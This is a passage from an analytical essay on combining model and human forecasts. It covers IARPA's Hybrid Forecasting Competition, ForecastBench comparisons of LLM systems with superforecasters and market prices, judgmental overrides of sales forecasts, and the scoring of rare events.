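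Benjamin and colleagues separately estimated that, on questions for which their strongest model had a forecast, adding model forecasts at the aggregation stage improved the Brier score by 2% to 3%. The backcast's 3% was instead a share of the gain, equal to about 0.001, or 0.3% of the score. If 2% to 3% is right for the 177 questions with a data series and models added nothing elsewhere, the improvement over all 398 questions would be about 1%, or 0.003 to 0.004. The backcast's estimate may be lower because it added the models to a larger crowd.

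The merged forecasts of people who could see a model's forecast scored 6% better than those of people who couldn't. No single stage had a statistically significant effect. All the estimates favour using models, but the evidence for any one way of using them is weak.

### Problems with the comparison

SAGE's winning method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. This fit IARPA's plans, since Goldstein had told prospective teams in 2016 that they would get the benchmark crowd's data. But SAGE's hybrid therefore drew on 1,085 people, while the comparison crowd had 538, so the headline margin combines the effect of the models with the effect of having more people. The 2% to 3% estimate is smaller but more relevant to blending, because it compares forecasts with and without the model.

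The two platforms also differed in ways unrelated to models. For example, SAGE recommended questions to people based on their interests and record, which improved scores by up to 7% compared with a standard ordering. A human-only platform could do the same. A team that wanted a 10% gain might get a good part of it from better question assignment and gentler extremizing, without building any models.

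Picking the best of 40 methods after the season overstates the winner's accuracy. If all 40 methods were equally good and each score included independent luck of about 0.003, the best would look about 0.006 better than it really was, almost a fifth of SAGE's margin. The control's score was also the best of many, so the two biases partly cancel. They would cancel less if SAGE's methods were more varied than the control's, which is plausible because SAGE could try different models as well as different ways of weighting people.

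### Would the model have done as well alone?

The official comparison can't show whether combining human and model forecasts beats either alone. Goldstein's slides put models with no human forecasts out of scope, along with simple averages of human and machine forecasts, on the grounds that intelligence work would always involve an analyst.

Benjamin and colleagues compared models with people on 153 questions. Their best model averaged an ARIMA forecast and an exponential smoothing forecast. It beat the plain average of people's forecasts but did slightly worse than the best aggregation of forecasts from people who had not seen model forecasts, partly because of a few very bad misses, some of which came from faulty data. Across questions, the correlation between the model's scores and the crowd's was only 0.3.

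Two sources that are nearly equal in accuracy and do badly on different questions are good candidates for blending. Since the crowd was slightly ahead of the model, a blend that improved on the crowd by 2% to 3% would have beaten both. This inference combines results from somewhat different models and sets of questions, so it is suggestive at best. But the earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on SAGE, also found that blending improved on the better source by about 2%.

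Berger and colleagues' results are less favourable to the crowd, because the time-series ensemble beat even large majority votes on their HFC questions. Those votes gave everyone equal weight and ignored their confidence, whereas SAGE's aggregation used probabilities and gave more weight to skilled forecasters. If the model was the better source on those questions, a gain over the crowd is little evidence that a hybrid would beat both.

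Good models were rare for questions without a data series. SAGE had some for elections, leaders' resignations and similar events, but they either covered very few questions or performed poorly. Most of the HFC's evidence that hybrids can beat both sources therefore comes from the structured questions.

### The 2018 trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018 and went less well for the models. Beger and Ward (2018), members of the SAGE team who had built its time-series forecasting system, analysed 156 of the trial's questions in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The average Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.39 for the model, 0.43 for Mechanical Turk workers and 0.32 for volunteers.

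On the 49 questions the model answered, it was roughly level with the paid workers, whose forecasts averaged about 0.38, and well behind the volunteers, whose forecasts averaged about 0.28. It looks better than the workers here, but its score covers only those 49 questions. Even the comparison on those questions is rough, because the groups spread their forecasts over them differently. The scores are also for single forecasts. Combining forecasts normally improves on such scores, so the model would probably have lost to a crowd of workers.

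Bugs explain some of this. The system sometimes aggregated data wrongly or fell behind the latest figures, and for oil production it used a substitute source that could differ substantially from the official one. IARPA's volunteers were also less active than expected, so paid workers joined two of the three experimental groups in May. This made it hard to separate the effects of charts and models from the effect of who was forecasting.

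The 2019 trial used only Mechanical Turk workers, with some screening for quality. In 2018 such workers had done clearly worse than volunteers, so SAGE's 10% gain in 2019 was over a fairly ordinary crowd. Proven forecasters would have been harder to beat, and a simple time-series model might have improved their forecasts less.

### The other teams

IARPA funded at least two other teams. Raytheon (2018) describes a system from its BBN subsidiary that gave people automated search and alerts, showed them the machine's reasoning, and weighted their forecasts by past accuracy. *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (HRL Laboratories, 2017) describes MATRICS, which treated algorithms as members of the crowd alongside people. Huber, Johnson and colleagues later presented that system at a conference (*MATRICS*, 2019). By the end of the programme, IARPA listed only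 Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California as its main research teams.

The Raytheon and HRL announcements predate the results. In *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, an article from the University of Southern California, Mesch (2020) reports that SAGE was more accurate than two competing systems on more than 400 questions in 2019. Mesch gives no scores and doesn't name the systems. Only two teams were finalists, so one of the competitors may have been the control platform. IARPA doesn't say which team achieved its 10% figure, but the figure closely matches SAGE's, so it is probably the result of the most successful hybrid. A typical hybrid may have gained less.

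### An open contest on similar questions

IARPA also ran a public contest alongside each trial. According to IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, the 2018 contest used largely the same questions as the HFC and gave entrants a live stream of the HFC's human forecasts. Entrants could combine these forecasts however they liked and add their own data or models. The benchmark was an ACE-style aggregate of the same stream, with extra weight for forecasters who updated often and for those who had completed training.

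BEEFERS, who came second overall, won a bonus that required a better score than both this benchmark and the best HFC team. DigitalDelphi came first overall but did not win the equivalent bonus for first place. This was possible because the contest ranked entrants by their total daily advantage over the benchmark, while the bonuses depended on average Brier scores.

IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, the page for the following year's contest, reports that the best 2018 methods were comparable with the benchmark and none was significantly better. Only two entrants used outside data or models, with mixed success. BEEFERS beat every HFC team, so any lead a funded hybrid had over the benchmark in 2018 must have been smaller than BEEFERS's.

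IARPA concluded that weighting people by accuracy, favouring recent forecasts and extremizing were very unlikely to produce significant further gains by themselves. Yet in the 2019 HFC trial, SAGE got nearly a third of its margin from changes to how it merged human forecasts, mostly from extremizing them less.

The 2019 contest had much better results. It scored 304 questions and paid bonuses based on how much entrants improved on the benchmark. IARPA published only the prizewinners' total payments, but subtracting the fixed prizes shows that the bonuses add up to $120,000. This was the full pool, which IARPA paid only if the first-place entrant improved on the benchmark by at least 20%. The individual bonuses imply improvements of at least 15% for second and third place, 10% for fourth and 5% for fifth.

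These percentages aren't directly comparable with SAGE's 10%, because the questions differed and SAGE's margin was over the best of many control methods. They do suggest that the standard ACE-style aggregate could be improved a lot. Entrants could submit their own judgement as well as model output, and IARPA's announcement doesn't describe the winning methods, so the 20% could have come from better models, a skilled person correcting the crowd, or both.

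## Structured questions, sparse data and thin crowds

SAGE blended its models with a crowd of hundreds, and its best models worked only on questions that had a data series. Many forecasting projects have less data or fewer people. A model adds less to a blend when poor data make it less accurate, and more when the crowd is less accurate because it is small.

Suppose a very large crowd would score 0.16 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, a model scores 0.20, and their disagreement *D* is 0.05. Suppose also that each person's forecast contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04). Averaging *n* people's forecasts reduces this variance to 0.04/*n*, which adds to both the crowd's score and *D*.

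| People | Crowd's score | Best weight on the model | Blend's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 36% | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 25% | 0.166 |
| 40 | 0.161 | 12% | 0.160 |

As the crowd shrinks, it loses its lead over the model and disagrees with it more, and both changes favour blending. Adding the model improves one person's score by 0.022 but forty people's by less than 0.001. Getting even the smaller gain by recruiting instead would take almost 100 more people.

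Poor data add random error to the model instead. This raises *D*, but it widens the crowd's lead over the model by the same amount. With a crowd of four, error that worsens the model's score from 0.20 to 0.26 halves the best possible gain from combining, from 0.004 to 0.002. Keeping the model's weight at 25% then yields no gain. With a short history, the model can also fail to find any pattern that the crowd has missed, in which case its best weight is zero.

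### What SAGE's models could cover

About 45% of the HFC's questions clearly matched a single data series. For the rest, Benjamin and colleagues had little success. Besides the models for elections and resignations, they tried reusing the answers to similar past questions and extracting information from ICEWS, a database of political events.

On 153 structured questions, SAGE's best model finished slightly behind a crowd whose members had seen charts of past data and so could judge trends by eye. The model was one of 28 candidates, and it clearly beat a neural network and a more elaborate regression model. The team took months to find it because a model's scores vary so much from question to question that a few dozen results are weak evidence of which model is better.

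The same problem makes it hard to say whether the crowd was really ahead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes/no forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 over a market price. By the same formula, 153 questions are enough to reliably detect only an edge of at least about 0.03, or 0.06 on SAGE's 0-to-2 scale. This estimate is rough because many of SAGE's questions had more than two answers. But SAGE's entire margin over the control group was 0.033, so a slight lead on 153 questions is close to a tie.

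The low correlation between the two sources' scores, 0.3, is more informative. Scores normally rise and fall together because some questions are hard for everyone. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested LLM systems that search the web before forecasting and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two typical systems. The scores of SAGE's model and crowd were much less correlated, which helps a blend. But some of the difference probably came from faulty data, which can make a model fail on questions that people find easy. Such failures lower the correlation without making a blend more useful.

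### Bad data cost more than missing data

SAGE's team first tried to cover as many questions as possible, which meant using some marginal data and some substitutes for the official source. The resulting forecasts were often extreme. Some scored very well, but more scored very badly. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and spent the time on quality control.

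The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the crowd gives the correct answer 70% and a model working from bad data gives it 1%. Giving the model 25% of the weight lowers the combined forecast to 53% and raises the squared error from 0.09 to 0.22. A good blend in the earlier example with *D* = 0.08 gained 0.005 per question, so one such failure wipes out the gain on about 27 other questions. Leaving a question to the crowd gives up only the 0.005. On these numbers, adding the model helps only if fewer than about one in 28 of its forecasts fail this way.

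Such failures are hard to catch. The OECD and OPEC sometimes revise past values when they publish new ones, so a model can learn from a history that no longer matches the official series. SAGE's own data platform introduced errors into counts of conflict events. Finding a fault often meant rebuilding a series by hand from its source, which the team found harder than choosing a good enough model. Before a question is given to a model, someone therefore has to check that the series, however long, is the one the organisers will use to settle the question.

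### Can anyone tell in advance which source will win?

A common rule is to use models for structured questions and people for unstructured ones. If this rule worked well, forecasters would have less need to blend the two, because they could pick the better source for each question.

SAGE's team compared the time-series model with the crowd across many question and data features, alone and in combination, and found no clear relationship between those features and which source did better. SAGE's overall accuracy did vary by question format, from best on yes/no questions to worst on those with several unordered answers, but not consistently by topic, region or duration.

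Late in the trial, the team had enough results to train a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees, to rate the model forecasts. It had some success. Benjamin and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.69 for spotting forecasts clearly worse than equal probabilities, and 0.60 for spotting forecasts that would beat the best crowd forecast. The second figure means that, given a random model forecast that beat the crowd and a random one that didn't, the algorithm had a 60% chance of rating the first higher. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect algorithm gives 1.

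An AUC of 0.60 isn't much use for choosing between sources. If the model is more accurate on half the questions and the algorithm's ratings follow bell curves, the algorithm would pick the better source about 57% of the time. The AUC of 0.69 is more promising. If a fifth of the model's forecasts were bad, discarding the most suspicious fifth would remove about 38% of the bad ones. Most of the discarded forecasts would have been fine, but losing a fine forecast does little harm compared with keeping a terrible one. The trial ended before the team could use such a filter.

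This search shows that once a question has a data series, knowing more about the question barely helps predict the winner. It doesn't quite test the common rule, because the time-series model only answered structured questions. With so few questions, the search could also have missed a weak predictor.

### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

ForecastBench comes closer to testing the rule, because it scores structured and mostly unstructured questions separately. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict counts, and 250 market questions, which come from forecasting sites. The machine forecasts come from LLM systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about statistical models.

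The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for a Brier score *B* on the 0-to-1 scale. Higher is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 50. The human benchmark is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the superforecasters were still ahead overall in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the LLM GPT-4.5. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that they led on both kinds of question in April 2026, and by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

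That lead didn't last. LLM systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). By July, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above them on market questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, suggests that dataset questions suit LLMs because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. The order of the two results fits the common rule, but they came only a couple of months apart.

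The human forecasts used for comparison are also rather old. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset questions. Their market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the pool of questions used to scale the index had become harder. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

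### Adding a machine to a market price

On market questions, most of these contests are between hybrids, because the question set includes a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw it too. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline LLMs with and without the price. Dominus finds that they score 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The combination was far better than the LLM alone but worse than the crowd alone, since copying the market price would have scored 70.9.

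More elaborate systems rarely did better. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, Dominus found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. This price was a demanding standard because it was ten days more recent than the one in the question set. No entry was significantly more accurate than the market after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions, compared with the market's 0.100. The 95% confidence interval for their advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so they may have improved on the market a lot or hardly at all.

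*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) similarly concludes from 25 rounds of ForecastBench that the superforecasters added far more information to the market price than LLMs did. But it used the same single round of human forecasts, so it is not independent confirmation.

Murphy compared an LLM system with a baseline that used no LLM on either kind of question. For market questions the baseline was the market price, and for dataset questions it was the base rate for that type of question. These are the Brier Index scores:

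| | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Price or base rate alone | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| LLM system | 83.8 | 62.7 |

The system was given the market price on market questions, so its score there is the score of a hybrid forecast. Its gain over the price was not statistically significant, though with 200 questions a real gain of that size could easily go undetected. Its gain over base rates on dataset questions was significant, but base rates are a much weaker benchmark than a market price.

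Statistical models also contributed to the dataset result. For series from DBnomics, a collection of economic data, Murphy used a simple statistical forecast instead of the LLM, which had done poorly with the raw numbers. For share prices and US economic series, the LLM received the history together with a statistical estimate. This fits the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which finds no established evidence that LLMs extend number series more accurately than specialised models. Xu and colleagues think text helps most when news such as a policy announcement has yet to show up in the data.

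Structured questions were no easier to forecast than market questions. The base-rate score of 58.3 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.17, while the market price's 81.5 corresponds to 0.03. Many dataset questions ask whether a value such as a share price will be higher on a later date, which can be close to a coin flip however long the history is. By contrast, about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. A model needs a series with a pattern, and plenty of data doesn't guarantee one.

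This evidence gives the common rule some support. Crowd prices are hard to improve on when a question is unstructured, and machines made clearer gains when there was a time series to work from. The benchmark offers much less evidence on blending a human crowd with a model on structured questions, because its only superforecaster data date from 2024. Byun and Wilder's combination of experts with GPT-5 on ForecastBench questions gained almost nothing.

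The market's uncertainty may be a better guide to when to blend than the type of question. Dominus finds that forecasters compared best with the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035 in Brier score for the average entry, but only 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Part of this pattern is expected, because almost any change to a correct and nearly certain forecast makes it worse. Still, it suggests blending only on questions where the crowd is unsure.

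More accurate models won't necessarily add more to a human crowd's forecast. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate LLM forecasts tend to correlate more with human aggregates. If the two sources become more alike, *D* shrinks, and the benefit of blending can fall even as the model's accuracy approaches the crowd's.

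### Removing people from the crowd

SAGE's users made about 73,000 forecasts, an average of 184 per question including updates. The aggregation method kept only the most recent 40%, or about 74 on an average question. Aggregating that many forecasts leaves little random error for a model to correct.

Benjamin and colleagues tested smaller crowds by removing random subsets of forecasters and recalculating the aggregate with and without model forecasts, using questions that their strongest model could answer. The human-only aggregate got worse as the crowd shrank, and including the model prevented much of the decline. SAGE's winning method suited small crowds because it gave a time-series model the weight of eight average forecasters. The model would have half the total weight alongside eight such forecasters but only a tenth alongside 72.

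Random removal simulates a thin crowd under favorable conditions. On a real platform, a question may attract few people because it is obscure, which also makes patchy data more likely. The model would then be weakest where it is most needed. But the few people who answer might be specialists, which would make the crowd better than its size suggests. The simulation can't show how often either happens, and Benjamin and colleagues treat the extent of the benefit as an open question.

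### Sending people where they help most

Another remedy for thin crowds is to redirect forecasters to other questions. SAGE recommended questions to each forecaster. After about two months, these recommendations consistently did better than a list sorted by closing date and popularity, and the advantage settled at about 7%. SAGE also hid popular questions that already had plenty of forecasts.

Benjamin and colleagues also simulated stricter ways of rationing forecasts. One excluded the worst performers each time a batch of questions closed. Another did this and also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

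| Forecasts used | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| Random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Worst performers excluded | 61% | 0.376 |
| Worst performers excluded, popular questions capped | 38% | 0.375 |

Removing 38% of forecasts at random worsened the score by only 0.005, so much of the crowd's work was redundant. Excluding the worst performers improved the score by 0.021, and the cap then removed nearly a quarter of the original forecasts without reducing accuracy. The total improvement was 5.5%, about twice what SAGE achieved by adding models to the aggregate. But the simulation's score with all forecasts included was much worse than the 0.307 of SAGE's best method, so the simulation probably started from a cruder way of combining people's forecasts. Excluding poor forecasters would help less if the method already gave them little weight.

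AI forecasters show a similar pattern. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

SAGE's simulation only deleted forecasts, so it doesn't show what people would have achieved on other questions. In the four-row example at the start of this section, going from two people to four improves the score by 0.010 without a model and by 0.005 with a good one. This suggests that, if the crowds are otherwise similar, an organiser would gain more by sending spare forecasters to questions without a usable model, which made up more than half of those in the HFC.

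## Rare events and breaks with the past

Coups, pandemics and wars are rare, but there have been enough of them to estimate how often they happen. People focused on the news tend to neglect such base rates, so a model that supplies them can improve a crowd's forecast. A model is less helpful when something has changed so much that its data no longer apply. People may then have information that the model can't take into account, and combining the two forecasts could make a good crowd forecast worse by moving it closer to past patterns.

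Forecasters can easily misjudge whether the past is still a good guide. Nairobi's next petrol price cap was lower after the drone attack on Saudi oil facilities, even though the attack had seemed like a reason to distrust the record of past prices.

### Starting from the base rate

Suppose countries of a certain kind have a coup in 1% of years. Unrest in the army precedes 80% of these coups, but it also occurs in 10% of the years without one. Out of 1,000 years, ten have a coup, eight of them after unrest, and another 99 have unrest but no coup. A coup therefore follows unrest in 8 of 107 cases, or about 7.5% of the time. Someone who remembers that unrest precedes most coups, but forgets how rare coups are, might estimate the chance at 50%.

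A recent market price may show the same tendency. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, after news of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The price had fallen to 5% by the time the article appeared. The WHO described two outbreaks as pandemics in the 20 years to 2025, H1N1 flu in 2009 and covid-19 in 2020. At that rate, the chance of a pandemic from any disease in an eight-month period is roughly 6%. The outbreak justified a higher forecast for hantavirus, but 19% was about three times the normal figure for all diseases combined. The later fall doesn't prove that the first price was wrong, since traders had learned more by then.

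Base rates can be uncertain too. A country with no coups in 30 years could still have an annual risk of almost 10%, because a risk that high would produce 30 years without a coup about 5% of the time. A model can narrow this uncertainty by pooling data from similar countries, but someone has to decide which countries are similar.

### Broken legs

Meehl, who started the argument over clinical and statistical prediction, gave the best-known example of when to ignore a model. An equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible forecaster would override the equation because it has no variable for broken legs.

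In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to override a formula see too many broken-leg exceptions, so they make more bad changes than good ones. In one study they cite, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain damage was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% when they worked from the same data, and in 75% when they could also see the formula's answer.

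The professor's case shows how reliable overrides need to be. Suppose a friend always changes the forecast from 90% to 0% on hearing of an injury. The professor stays at home if the leg is really broken, but the chance of going out is still 90% if the friend has misunderstood and the injury is trivial. The friend's forecasts then beat the equation's only if more than half of the reported injuries are real.

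An equal-weight blend, which forecasts 45%, beats the equation if more than a quarter of the injuries are real and beats the friend if fewer than three-quarters are. For example, if 30% are real, the professor goes out 63% of the time. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the expected scores are then 0.31 for the equation, 0.63 for the friend and 0.27 for the blend. A blend can therefore beat both sources even when most overrides are mistakes.

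### Managers and next month's sales

Companies provide a good test of this because their managers routinely override statistical forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. Three were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household cleaning products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. At each company, software forecast a product's sales from its past sales, using exponential smoothing or a similar method. Staff from sales, marketing and production then met to discuss promotions, price changes, the weather and other news, and agreed on a final forecast.

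Their 2006 working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives detailed results for forecasts one period ahead. The manufacturers' managers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, depending on the company. The table shows the errors in the forecasts they changed, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Direction of change | Model, average error | Managers, average error | Model, median error | Managers, median error |
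|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Managers usually had a good reason when they lowered a forecast. Their downward changes cut the manufacturers' average error by 20 percentage points. Simply using the previous month's sales as the forecast would have given an error of 41.4% in the same cases, so the managers did more than make up for a poor model.

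Upward changes slightly lowered the manufacturers' median error but raised their average error by more than 10 points. A few very bad changes caused most of that increase. About a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the model's original forecast. After a change in the wrong direction, 43% of the next upward changes were wrong as well. This suggests optimism more than bad timing, the possibility Fildes and colleagues considered that managers had expected the effect of a promotion too early.

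The retailer's dreadful results aren't a fair test. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand. The staff called this estimate a forecast, although it was deliberately higher than the sales they expected.

Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Of the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half were right, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a manager needs a solid reason to risk a big change, whereas many small ones are just tinkering. Cancelling the smaller half would not have made the forecasts more accurate, though Fildes and Goodwin may be right that small changes are a waste of time. In a test on later data, cancelling them raised the manufacturers'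 average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones.

The manufacturers' changes lowered the average error by 3.6 points across all the forecasts that managers changed. The working paper's figures imply that a ban on upward changes would have increased this gain to about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin put it at more than 20 points, but that is the gain on the downward changes alone.

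Even 9 points may overstate the benefit of the ban, because percentage errors penalize high forecasts more than low ones. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 200 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 50 has an error of 50%. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013), Andrey Davydenko and Fildes used a measure that treats both kinds of error alike and found that managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average, although the adjustments reduced accuracy by some traditional measures.

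*Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared macroeconomic forecasts that economists had adjusted with the same models' unadjusted forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions, which suggests that the economists often had useful information the models lacked.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl were therefore right that people override too often, but many of the managers' overrides contained real information. A company could learn which overrides to trust by recording the reason for each one and checking it against later sales. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

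### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight. In five business forecasting situations, a combination always did better than either alone. Its *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained, averaged 0.09 higher than that of the better single source. They describe this as a 16% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65.

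This is strong evidence for combining, because the comparison is with the better source. But *R*² measures how well forecasts follow the ups and downs of the outcome. A manager who always forecasts twice the actual sales would get a perfect *R*², so *R*² is a poor measure of the optimism that hurt the companies in the later study.

Averaging also helps with quantities in a way it can't on a single yes/no question, because the outcome can fall between the two forecasts. If the model forecasts sales of 100, the manager forecasts 140 and the company sells 115, the average of 120 is closer than either forecast.

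Fildes and colleagues tried the equal-weight rule on their four companies. Since the managers had already seen the model's forecast, averaging the two simply halved each change the managers had made. They also fitted weights for the model's forecast and the managers' change on about 80% of the data, and tested all the methods on the rest. These are the median errors in the test:

| Direction of change | Model | Managers | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
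|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, down | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, up | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, down | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

Equal weights beat both sources at the manufacturers, although only one of the three companies accounts for the gain on downward changes. Equal weights did less well on average error, which for the manufacturers' upward changes was 38.1%, compared with 42.5% for the managers and 32.3% for the model. This method only halves each change, so half of a very bad one remains in the forecast.

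Fitted weights did best at the retailer, where they also beat both sources on average error. The staff's figures consistently overstated sales, but they contained information about which products would sell, and the fitted weights could correct for the excess. This correction only works while the bias stays the same. Fildes and colleagues warn that managers who know a formula will correct their forecasts may put in less effort, or exaggerate to compensate.

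In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2011), Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied monthly pharmaceutical sales forecasts by about fifty experts. They similarly found that a weighted combination of the model and expert forecasts was usually the most accurate. The best weights were closer to half and half when actual sales fell between the two forecasts more often.

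### Why rare events are hard to score

Forecasters of rare events such as coups may wait years for useful feedback, whereas managers who forecast sales can check their errors against new figures every month. Large errors in forecasts of rare events can also have little effect on the score. If ten events occur in 1,000 questions, answering 1% every time scores 0.0099 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, and answering 5% every time scores 0.0115. The second forecaster overstates the risk fivefold but scores only 0.0016 worse.

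Averaging the two gives 3%, which scores 0.0103, better than the 5% forecast but worse than the 1% forecast. No other weights would beat the 1% forecast either, because a blend can beat the better source only if the accuracy gap is smaller than the disagreement *D*, and here both are 0.0016. If one source gives the correct base rate, mixing in a different constant can only make the forecast worse.

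With few questions, luck can put the worse forecaster ahead. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 26% chance that at least two events occur in 100 questions. Someone who always answered 2% would then score better than someone who always gave the correct 1%. It would take about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the 5% significance level.

Useful warnings also improve the Brier score only slightly. A crowd might give a 25% chance on 20 of the 1,000 questions, with the event occurring in five of them, and 0.5% on the other 980, where the other five events occur. It would have flagged half of the wars or coups with only 15 false alarms, which would be useful to a foreign ministry, but its score would be 0.0087, compared with 0.0099 for answering 1% every time. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than 5,000 questions. The 2019 HFC trial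 had 398, so if its events had been this rare, only about four would have happened.

A study that finds no significant gain from blending on rare events may have had little chance of finding one. But one or two surprising events can also produce most of a hybrid's apparent lead, so it is worth checking whether the hybrid still leads without them.

### Averaging small probabilities

The choice of averaging method matters more when probabilities are small. Suppose a model gives a coup a 1% chance and a crowd gives it 20%. The plain average is 10.5%, but the log-odds average is about 4.8%. The plain average will have the better Brier score only if such events happen more than 7.6% of the time.

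Which average makes more sense depends on why the crowd and the model disagree. The crowd may believe that a broken leg has made the model's record irrelevant. If there is an even chance that the crowd is right, the probability of a coup is half of 20% plus half of 1%, which is the plain average. But if both forecasts are noisy estimates of the same risk, each as likely to double the true odds as to halve them, the log-odds average is more natural.

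Log-odds averaging is risky when a model gives an event almost no chance just because its data contain no examples. If the model's forecast is 0.01% instead of 1%, its plain average with the crowd's 20% barely changes, staying at about 10%. The log-odds average falls to 0.5%, so the model's forecast nearly overrides the crowd's. After a break with the past, this could be a serious mistake. Setting a minimum for the model's probability, based on how many years of data it has, would limit the error.

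### Wars, coups and market prices

People most often claim to see broken legs, unusual facts that justify overriding a model, when they forecast politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared experts' forecasts of political and economic outcomes with simple rules that extrapolated from the past, and the experts generally did no better than the rules. He tested individual experts, and a crowd of them would have been harder to beat. SAGE, by contrast, had few useful models for political events.

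When there is no good model, people can estimate the base rate themselves. Zellner and colleagues describe a procedure by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong in which experts list past cases and rate how similar each is to the present one. This makes them consult the past before they decide that the present case is special. The procedure raised accuracy from 32% to 46% when experts predicted the decisions made in eight conflicts. However, eight conflicts is a small sample, and choosing the right decision from a list is different from estimating the probability of a war.

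Market prices offer far more data. *The knowability of the future*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, analyses about a million resolved contracts from four platforms, in twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years. Overall, the prices were well calibrated, so events priced at 20%, for example, happened about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. According to Blizovsky (2026), in Hayadan's Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study*, the markets overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

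Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that prices in political markets on the trading sites Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50%. Most coups and wars are much less likely than that, so such prices overstate their chances, which fits the bias in forecasts of military conflicts.

A base-rate model would lower inflated prices, but also the occasional price that is high for a good reason. A correction fitted to past prices could remove the average bias without a model, though it would have to differ by topic because election prices are biased in the opposite direction.

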